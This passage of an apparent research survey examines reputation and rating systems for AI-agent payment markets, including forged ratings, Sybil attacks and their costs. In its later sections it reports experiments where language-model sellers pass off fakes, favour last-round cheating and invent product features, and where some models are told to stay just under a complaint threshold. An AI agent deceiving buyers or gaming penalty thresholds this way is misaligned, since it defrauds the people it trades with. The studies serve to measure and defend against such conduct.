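### Who writes the ratings on ERC-8004?

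Ratings could in principle show whether the buyer was satisfied, which payments can't. Xiong and colleagues collected all 155,300 ratings that the ERC-8004 registries on three networks received between their launch and 13 May 2026. To find reviewers who might be working together, they traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first sent it money, then to that account's first funder, and so on back to the start of the chain. They flagged reviewers whose chains started at the same account, even if the reviewers were on different networks.

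| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's average to 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Ling and colleagues never treat a shared funder as proof that wallets are under common control, because a platform may fund the wallets of many separate customers. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts, but an ordinary account can also fund many independent users. Looking for shared funders also misses a forger who funds each wallet from a different source.

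But the reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion. Members of the largest groups worked through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores with the same labels. On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 flagged reviewers wrote 96 per cent of the ratings still in force. For agents that also had other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the average by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. This pattern looks more like automated filling of the registry than ballot stuffing for particular sellers.

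Manipulation costs little because most agents have few ratings. An agent with two ratings that average 85 reaches 90 with one more rating of 100, and one extra top rating is also enough for the median agent on each network. The forger pays only the network fee for posting the rating. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of the manipulation.

ERC-8004's built-in average doesn't discount repeat ratings or weight ratings by deal size. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times, and the average includes all of those ratings. The contract also doesn't restrict ratings to a fixed scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

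De Rossi and colleagues warn in their draft standard that a summary of ratings from all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and they expect others to build systems that rate the reviewers. The draft let callers request a summary without choosing reviewers, and it accepted ratings only from clients the agent had authorised. The deployed contract no longer requires authorisation, but it computes an average only if the caller supplies a list of reviewers, as Xiong and colleagues explain. A caller can still get the unfiltered average by listing everyone who has rated the agent. Xiong and colleagues found that the expected systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet.

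Reviewers are also scarce. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, counted the reviewers of about 34,000 registered agents and found that 95 per cent had none and 4 per cent had exactly one. A rule about how much ten reviewers should count would therefore apply to almost none of these agents.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry limit how much each reviewer or funder can contribute, use a median instead of an average, and give more weight to reviewers who can prove they dealt with the agent. They also suggest tying a rating's weight to the money paid. These last two rules would leave almost no ratings to count today, because at most 0.6 per cent of ratings on any network come with proof of payment. On Base, 94 per cent of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that x402 uses.

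### Anduin rates sellers from payments alone

Anduin, the rating system by Ramji and colleagues, uses only payments, not ratings. Their data cover 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that 162,882 buyers made to 50,390 sellers on 16 blockchains. The payments span 157 days, from March to August 2026, and the median payment was one cent.

Ramji and colleagues represent the payments as a graph that links each buyer to every seller it has paid, with each link weighted by how much the two have traded. To rate a seller that a buyer has never used, Anduin looks for three-link routes from the buyer to a seller it already pays, then to another customer of that seller, and finally to the new seller, which this customer also pays. Ramji and colleagues call the customer in the middle a co-user. Customers who sell nothing can help others find sellers in Anduin, because paying the same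 seller is enough to connect two buyers, but they can't in AgentValve, the system by Zhang and colleagues.

Each link can carry only as much trust as its weight, as in Bazaar's maximum flow. Ramji and colleagues propose three ways to combine the trust from different routes. In their example, a buyer has paid $4 to a seller it knows. One co-user has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to a seller new to the buyer, and a second co-user has paid $1 to each seller.

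- The maximum flow is $4, because both co-users have to share the buyer's $4 link.
- The summed flow gives each co-user its own copy of the buyer's link. The first can carry $4 and the second $1, so the rating is $5.
- The amplified flow multiplies the buyer's link by the number of co-users who paid the new seller, which makes it $8. The co-users share this larger link, and the first one can use all of it, so the rating is $8.

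The maximum flow can never exceed what the buyer has spent in total, so popular sellers often reach the same limit. Maximum flow produced ties for 78 per cent of the buyers tested. The other two ratings relax this limit so that the buyer can tell these sellers apart.

### Why a fake rating costs real money

Ramji and colleagues prove that, for all three ratings, a forger who spends m dollars with outside sellers can't raise its own seller's rating above m, no matter how many accounts it opens.

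The proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the forger's seller, so every route to that seller passes through a fake co-user. To become a co-user, a fake account has to pay a seller that the honest buyer already uses, and the forger doesn't get that money back. These payments total m, and every route crosses one of them, so the maximum flow can't exceed m. In the summed flow, each fake co-user adds at most what it has paid to these sellers, so the total is again at most m. The amplified flow enlarges only the honest buyer's own links, so the same limit holds. Payments between the forger's own accounts can't raise any of these flows above m.

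The limit is weaker in practice than it sounds. The forger receives goods for the m dollars, so it loses little if it needs the data anyway. A seller with some honest customers also gains trust through them, so a value imbalance attack is still possible.

The proof also holds only if the forger controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses, and a single bad purchase can break this condition. Suppose the buyer once paid $1 to a cheat. The cheat can then have a fake account pay $1 to the seller account the buyer paid and $1 to a new seller that the cheat also owns, and it keeps both dollars. Each fake account costs two network fees and adds $1 to the new seller's summed or amplified flow, so a hundred accounts add $100. The maximum flow would stay at $1, because the buyer's link to the cheat carries only $1. A buyer agent could prevent this by removing a seller from its list of known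 sellers after a bad purchase.

Anduin has no penalty factor for bad purchases, because a payment record doesn't show whether the goods were any good. A disappointing purchase raises the seller's rating as much as a satisfactory one. A cheating seller's rating falls only when its old payments drop out of the period that Anduin counts.

### Which weight best predicts the next seller?

Anduin applies a repeat discount or a value weight through the weight of each link, and Ramji and colleagues compared several such weightings. They computed ratings from 90 days of payments up to 21 June 2026, then checked which new seller each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Two measures show how well a rating predicted that choice. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the chosen seller ranks above another candidate picked at random, so an uninformative rating scores 0.5. The first-place rate is the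 share of buyers whose chosen seller ranked first. The lists had 381 sellers on average, so guessing would get the top place right about once in 400 tries.

| Rating | Ranking accuracy | First-place rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified flow, weighted by dollars | 0.859 | 22.5% |
| Amplified flow, dollars plus 1.7 cents per payment | 0.869 | 22.8% |
| Amplified flow, logarithm of dollars | 0.862 | 23.6% |
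| Amplified flow, number of payments | 0.877 | 23.5% |
| Amplified flow, number of calendar days with a payment | 0.881 | 25.5% |
| Number of co-users who paid the seller | 0.880 | 23.2% |
| Money co-users paid the seller | 0.749 | 12.1% |
| All payments the seller received | 0.807 | 3.7% |

Weighting by plain dollars performed worst among the amplified flows. 51.1 per cent of buyer-seller pairs share only one payment, and on 59.3 per cent of links a single payment makes up more than 90 per cent of the dollar weight. The weight therefore mostly reflects the price of one purchase, which is a poor measure of how much the buyer values the seller.

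Taking logarithms changed little because most links between buyers and sellers are tiny. The formula is log(1 + x), where x is the total in dollars a buyer has paid a seller, so a one-cent total becomes almost exactly 0.01. Only links worth a dollar or more shrink noticeably. Adding 1.7 cents to each payment has a stronger effect at these prices, because a ten-cent payment then counts about four times as much as a one-cent payment instead of ten times.

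Weighting by the number of calendar days on which a buyer bought did best on both measures. This discounts repeat purchases, because a second purchase on the same day adds nothing, and it fits the statistical case against counting a burst of requests in full. Counting co-users, which ignores both repeat purchases and money, did almost as well as the best flow ratings. In a market of one-cent payments, the amount paid therefore appears to add little to predictions of a buyer's next choice.

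These differences are small, however. The test had only 813 buyers, so 23.6 and 23.5 per cent differ by about one buyer. The gap between calendar days and number of payments is about 16 buyers, and chance alone could move rates like these by one or two points. The length of the period mattered about as much as the choice of weight. With dollars plus fees, the first-place rate was 12.9 per cent when Anduin used 15 days of payments, 24.7 per cent with 30 days and 22.8 per cent with 90.

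Like Bazaar, Anduin limits what any one customer can contribute. Suppose Seller A makes 100 one-cent sales to one buyer in a single day, Seller B makes one one-cent sale to each of 100 buyers, and Seller C makes a single one-dollar sale. Suppose also that a new buyer regularly uses a weather service, and that every customer of A, B and C has paid that service one cent on five different days.

| Weight | A | B | C |
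|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $0.05 | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Payments | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Calendar days | 1 | 100 | 1 |

B leads by a wide margin under every weight. A's customer has paid the weather service only five times, so the customer's other 95 purchases from A do not count.

### The price of first place

To measure the attack cost, Ramji and colleagues added a dishonest seller to the data and had it target all 813 buyers at once. They used dollars plus fees as the weight for the flow ratings and assumed a fee of 1.7 cents per payment.

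| Ranking by | First place | Top 5 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money co-users paid the seller | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| All payments received | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
| Maximum flow | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Summed flow | $4,330 | $1,420 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

Ranking by co-users' spending costs almost nothing to manipulate. A forger can make one tiny payment to a seller that many buyers use, then pay itself an enormous sum. Weighting payments by value is safe only when the forger can't get the money back, such as when it pays outside sellers.

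The $217,539 for ranking by payments received is misleading, and a place in the top 25 costs only $310. The larger figure corresponds to about 12.8 million payments, more than half of all payments in the 90 days, so one seller must have had a very large lead. Given what Ling and colleagues found, that lead may well have been inflated too.

For the amplified flow, a forger would have to pay $8,259 to reach first place with all the buyers, a fifth of the $41,331 they had spent in the 90 days. That is about $10 per buyer, but forgers pay the least relative to what they can gain when they target the largest buyers. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and reaching first place with it alone costs $291, or 2.3 per cent of its spending. The 734 small buyers had spent $3,765 between them, and adding them to an attack on the 79 largest costs another $2,769.

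The attack could cost less in practice. The weight credits each payment with an extra 1.7 cents for the network fee, whoever pays it. If a facilitator pays the fee instead of the forger, a one-cent payment to an outside seller earns 2.7 cents of rating, and the attack could cost little more than a third as much. Ramji and colleagues say their results don't depend much on the size of the fee, but they assume the forger pays it.

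No one has estimated the cost of attacking the weights that predicted best. Ramji and colleagues left calendar days out of the cost comparison because a forger has to wait for each additional day, and they saw no sound way to convert that wait into dollars. But a forger can avoid the wait by using more accounts. A hundred fake co-users that each pay an outside seller one cent on the same afternoon add as much to the rating as one fake co-user that pays on a hundred days. The attack may therefore cost closer to the $358 for counting co-users than to $8,259.

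Having to wait doesn't seem to deter forgers much. Ling and colleagues found that 73 per cent of all x402 payers were active on only one day, compared with about 2 per cent of the wallets behind fictitious and internal payments. The median payer behind fictitious payments stayed active for 220 days, compared with 16 for the median customer of a listed service. Scripts therefore normally make long series of purchases on different days, which real customers rarely do.

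### How far the test reaches

Anduin's test measures whether a rating predicts what buyers choose, not whether they chose well. If many agents pick the first entry in the same directory, a rating that predicts their choices will score that entry highly, even if its data are wrong. Checking quality would require knowing what each seller delivered, which the payment record doesn't contain.

The 813 buyers are also unusual. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following month, and 813 of those tried a new seller that at least two buyers had already paid. The other 99.4 per cent give no information about how well the ratings work. In about 9 per cent of the counted cases, the chosen seller wasn't on the buyer's list of candidates.

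Some test buyers may not be independent either. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself but kept loops between different wallets of one owner. These loops are mostly harmless to an honest buyer, because a group of fake wallets that pays only its own seller has no link to any seller the buyer uses, so Anduin never recommends that seller. In the test, though, wallets that follow the same script would probably move on to the same new seller, making their choices easy to predict from one another. Rerunning the test without the groups that Ling and colleagues identified would show how much of the accuracy comes from such wallets.

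## How do language-model agents trade when a reputation score is in force?

Payment records don't show what a seller delivered, but in a simulated market the experimenter knows the true quality of every good and can count the frauds. Three experiments used language models as sellers in such markets. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) let sellers choose the quality of their goods and lie about it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let them invent product features. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) gave one seller up to nine accounts.

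| | Lei and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Karten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Seller models | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Buyers | 10, all GPT-4o | a simple program | 12, run by Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4 |
| Rounds | 10 | 5 or 6 | 50 |
| Repetitions | 5 | 30 | 3 |
| Score | numbers of good and bad ratings | falls when many customers complain | share of good ratings among the last ten |

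None of the three studies tested giving less weight to a buyer's repeat ratings or more weight to larger deals. Each score counts every rating or complaint equally, regardless of who sends it or how much that buyer paid.

### Sellers whose ratings cost them nothing

In the market of Lei and colleagues, a high-quality good costs $4 to make and sells for $8, and a low-quality good costs $2 and sells for $3. The platform sets the price by advertised quality, so a seller makes a $6 profit by passing off a low-quality good as a high-quality one. An honest sale makes $4 on a high-quality good and $1 on a low-quality one. The buyer loses $4 on each fake. Each seller can spend $18 a round on production, which is enough for nine fakes at a total profit of $54 or four honest high-quality goods at a total profit of $16. Buyers see how many good and bad ratings each seller has but learn the true quality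 only after paying.

The buyers had so much money that they bought every unit on offer, whatever the seller's ratings. A bad rating therefore did not reduce a seller's sales, and a profit-maximising seller would have sold only fakes. The sellers were told, however, that a higher rating may attract more buyers. In an average run, 46 of the 357 goods they sold were fakes (13 per cent), and they earned $1,234 in total, compared with $5,400 if they had sold only fakes. Lei and colleagues ran no market without ratings, so GPT-4o may have sold few fakes as much because of its training as because of the ratings.

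They also interviewed the sellers every round about five ways of exploiting a reputation system.

| Plan | Answers in favour |
|---|---|
| Cheat in the last round | 100% |
| Re-enter under a clean record after many bad ratings | 63% |
| Cheat at the start, before any ratings are visible | 43% |
| Buy a good reputation with low prices, perhaps to exploit it later | 23% |
| Cheat while recent ratings are still hidden | 16% |

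These are choices between two prepared answers to a hypothetical question, so they are weaker evidence than the sales. Every seller read in the re-entry question that it had many bad reviews from past fraud, whatever its real record. The fourth question was meant to detect value imbalance, but sellers in this market can't set prices, and no good costs more than $8. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a language model would build a reputation on small sales in order to cheat on a large one. Sellers did re-enter, about once each per run, although a bad record carried no penalty.

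In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with a warrant. The seller stakes $8 on the claim, and a buyer who receives lower quality can pay $1 to challenge it and collect the stake. A fake earns the seller $6 if unchallenged and loses $2 if successfully challenged. If buyers challenge a share p of fakes, a fake earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once p exceeds a quarter. Fakes fell from 46 to 14 per run, sellers' profits rose by 32 per cent and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

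The stake for a low-quality claim is only $2, so the stake grows with the price, much like Kerr and Cohen's escrowed trust units. This gives some support to tying a seller's risk to the size of the deal. But the simulated check is always accurate and costs only an eighth of the price, while a real check on a one-cent quote would cost a larger share.

Messages about financial trouble did not make the sellers cheat more. Lei and colleagues posted news in the sellers' chat channel of higher platform fees, a price war or a large loan payment due within a week, and there were 7 to 10 fakes per run, against 46 in the main comparison. The chat channel was also new in these runs, so it may explain the drop. Warrants almost eliminated fakes under two of the three kinds of pressure but hardly reduced them in the price war.

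### Setting a penalty from complaints alone

A platform usually can't check what sellers delivered. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for that situation and tested it on language-model merchants that write listings for products from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. A merchant sees some of a product's true features and can add others. An invented feature makes the listing more attractive but may bring complaints. Instructing the models to be honest did little. Under competition, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added were false.

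The platform observes only D, the share of a merchant's customers who complain in a round. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, and some misled ones never complain. The platform then changes the merchant's rating r, which lies between 0 and 1:

r ← r + h(1 − r) − c(1 + kr) × max(0, D − t)

h is how fast a rating recovers by itself, and c is how strong the penalty is. Complaints up to the threshold t have no effect, and k makes the penalty grow with the rating.

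The threshold t protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. Under a flat penalty of cD, recovery and penalty balance when an honest merchant's rating is 1 − cp/h, where p is the share of customers who complain by mistake. Any flat penalty strong enough to deter a liar would also hurt honest merchants. The platform can estimate p from the merchants with the fewest complaints and set t a little higher. In the experiments, p was 5 per cent and t was about 7.5 per cent.

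With the factor 1 + kr, the same fraud lowers a higher-rated seller's score more, whereas under the older formulas it lowers it less. Under Gaur and Sharma's rule, a seller rated 0.95 loses about a thirteenth as much as a seller rated 0.37. With k at 3.6, the value Yang and colleagues use, the higher-rated seller loses almost twice as much. They argue that customers scrutinise a trusted seller less, so each complaint against it represents more misled buyers. But the platform can't measure how much less often those customers complain. The value of 3.6 follows from an assumption, and the simulated customers behave according to the same assumption, so the test was bound to favour the rule.

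The rule, which Yang and colleagues call CARP, gave the best combined result for buyers and honest merchants with all four models. Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96 per cent under the beta formula and 91 per cent under a flat penalty.

### The penalty alone did not change the sellers

Yang and colleagues found that merchants hardly reacted to losing reputation and sales. They compared four groups. The first received neither a penalty nor a note, the second a neutral note without a penalty, and the third both the neutral note and the penalty. The third group invented about as many features as the groups without the penalty. Only the fourth group changed its behavior, and its merchants received a reminder in their prompts after any round in which their score had fallen. The reminder told them to look at their reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might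 have reduced them.

When the reminder stayed in the merchant's memory, it lowered the share of invented features by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed models, even though it never mentioned honesty. Explaining the link between false claims, reputation and sales in every prompt was much less effective, and about half of the added features were still false.

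The penalty-factor calculations in earlier sections assume a seller that compares what it gains by cheating with what it loses. These merchants did not make that comparison unprompted, so a larger penalty might not have deterred them either. Yang and colleagues compare different rules rather than one rule at several strengths, so the effect of penalty size on sellers remains unknown. The operator of an open payment network cannot add a reminder to a seller's prompt, so a penalty there would work mainly by sending buyers elsewhere.

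Some sellers will calculate how much they can mislead buyers without being penalised. When Yang and colleagues told the models to stay just below the threshold, the models went far over it, inventing 47 to 77 per cent of the features they added, and lost their ratings. A seller that calculated perfectly would have escaped any penalty while misleading about 2 per cent of buyers. Stronger models, or a short script, would probably come closer to that result.

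The threshold also allows the attacks that repeat discounts and value weights are meant to stop. Suppose a seller cheats on one sale in 38 and every victim complains. If 5 per cent of the other customers complain by mistake, D is exactly 7.5 per cent and the seller is not penalised. If the 37 honest sales are worth one cent each and the fraudulent one is worth $1,000, the seller has carried out a value imbalance attack without lowering its rating. Weighting each customer by the amount they paid would raise D to almost 100 per cent.

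Sham sales would dilute D in the same way. A seller with 20 complaints from 100 customers could add 167 sham sales and bring D down to 7.5 per cent. A single accomplice could make all of them, but if the system counted each buyer once, the seller would need 167 accounts. CARP therefore needs a repeat discount on the total number of customers rather than on praise.

### One seller behind nine accounts

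The sellers in *Agent Bazaar* list used cars worth between $5,000 and $50,000. One dishonest operator runs 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 seller accounts. Each of its accounts sells cars of the lowest quality, with flattering descriptions written in its own style. Each round, a buyer sees the price, description and seller's reputation for up to five listings and can buy at most one car. After a purchase, the buyer learns the car's true quality and rates the seller. The operator replaces any account whose reputation falls below 0.3 with a new one that starts at 0.8.

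Buyers avoided most of the fraud. With three dishonest accounts, their operator took less than 5 per cent of all revenue. With nine, which was three quarters of all accounts, it took between 10 and 17 per cent, depending on the buyer model. Buyers also chose not to buy more often, and total purchases dropped from about ten a round to six.

The dishonest accounts' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers stayed close to 1, but the buyers didn't use this gap consistently. A simple rule in code that excluded every seller rated below 0.85 would have blocked both the dishonest accounts whose scores had fallen and the new ones. It would also have blocked honest newcomers, who start at the same 0.8. Karten and colleagues ran some markets with the reputation hidden but give results only for those in which buyers could see it, so we don't know how much the score itself contributed.

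One of the two methods tested for strengthening the buyers was a prompt that lists the usual price range for each quality, warns that some sellers misdescribe their cars, and tells the buyer to weigh the description, the seller's reputation and its own past purchases. With six dishonest accounts and Gemini buyers, the prompt cut the operator's share of revenue by about 30 per cent, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

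The second is training. Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning in seven steps of 16 simulated markets each. The reward combined spotting the dishonest accounts, the buyer's own gains and the health of the market. As the model improved, the number of dishonest accounts rose from three to about seven. It detected 88 per cent of them before training and 92 per cent afterwards, and it bought from them 11 per cent of the time. The gain in detection is small, but the later markets were harder. The model also bought from honest sellers only 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so some of its success may come from general caution. It trained against sellers run by a fixed model, and Karten and colleagues say they have not tested it against sellers who keep adapting.

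The operator in this market never buys from itself. If it did, one accomplice could give any account a perfect score by making ten sham purchases, enough to fill the window of ten ratings. If the score kept only each buyer's latest rating, as Sporas does, the operator would need ten accomplice accounts. The operator's accounts also cheat in every sale, although the range of prices would suit a value imbalance attack, in which a seller builds a reputation with ten honest sales of $5,000 cars and then cheats on one sale at $50,000. A score weighted by value would show that the seller had never sold anything so expensive.

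### How buyer agents read a seller's record

Buyer agents respond strongly to ratings. In the shopping tests of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of 17 models. When the ratings were equal, price became much more important. If a small lead in rating can decide a sale, a seller gains most from rating increases that move it past a rival, so the cost of reaching first place matters a great deal.

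Models differ in how strongly they respond to a reputation score. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025) found similar differences in how models respond to price, ratings and reviews. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) had models choose between real Amazon sellers of the same product. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tended to favour low prices, and Mistral Nemo high ratings. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 48 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent when the prompt told it to care about price.

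In another test by Khan and colleagues, models judged a news source differently when given its age in years instead of its founding date, though the two are equivalent. A model given a list of past deals with buyers and amounts may therefore weigh it in ways the designer doesn't expect. It seems safer to apply the repeat discount and the value weight in ordinary code and give the model the finished score.

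Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, come closest to measuring how agents respond to the number of past deals. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one listing, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table gives the resulting price premium for headphones.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
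|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

To GPT-4o, a sentence citing a thousand customers was worth no more than a neutral one, while a sentence citing ten thousand was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. The sentences with larger numbers also call the product a best-seller, which may explain the jump as much as the count does. On a coffee machine, a recommendation by experts in the right field was worth about 22 per cent to GPT-4o, against only 1.9 per cent for one by audio experts.

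The models had no evidence for any of these claims. Requiring proof from the payment record would be of only limited help, because 10,000 sham payments at 1.7 cents each cost about $170, which a seller would recover with ten sales at the higher price.

More capable models are better at ignoring false claims of popularity. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), restaurants and building contractors wrote their own descriptions, and some were given false claims of awards or 50,000 satisfied customers. Over five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, while GPT-4o and two small open models sent these businesses more money. The buyers had no reputation score to check the claims against and did not learn from past deals.

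All the models also favoured the first offer they received, accepting it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepting the third. Even a good reputation score can't help a buyer that accepts an offer before comparing sellers. Tran and Cohen's buyer agent avoids this by removing disreputable sellers before it chooses, and a language-model buyer could use the same filter.

At least one shopping assistant already limits how much the number of reviews counts. *MACS* (2026) ranks products by a formula that adds points for price, rating and technical specifications, plus

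min(n/200, cap)

where n is the number of reviews. The cap stops one very popular product from winning on volume alone. It limits what a forger can gain from extra reviews, but it counts reviews rather than reviewers.

None of these studies varied how much earlier customers had paid a seller, so we don't know how a language-model buyer would react to that amount.

### Where the simulated markets differ from real ones

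Simulated buyers in the markets of Lei and colleagues and Karten and colleagues always find out what they bought, but an agent that pays for a weather forecast may never learn that the seller made it up. Simulated buyers also don't use the goods, so *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) had to give them experiences, drawn from the text of 18,443 real reviews of 120 products, before they could write plausible reviews. The simulation could not predict ratings from the product listing alone.

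Trade among language models is also more concentrated than trade among people. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) compares four sets of simulated markets with a 2011 laboratory experiment on human subjects. Among sellers with at least one customer, human sellers served about 1.6 customers on average, and simulated sellers served between 2.5 and 4.0. Reputation increased the share of sellers who made a sale in the human experiment and in all the simulated markets, but the share remained lower in the simulations.

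Such crowding would weaken a rule that rewards sellers for having many different buyers. If most buyer agents run on the same few models, a hundred separate owners may choose the same seller for the same reason and overlook the same faults. The effective-number formula for repeat ratings would then also apply to buyers that share a model. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred of them count as about nine independent buyers. A payment record identifies the account that paid but not the model behind it, so a public score couldn't easily correct for this.
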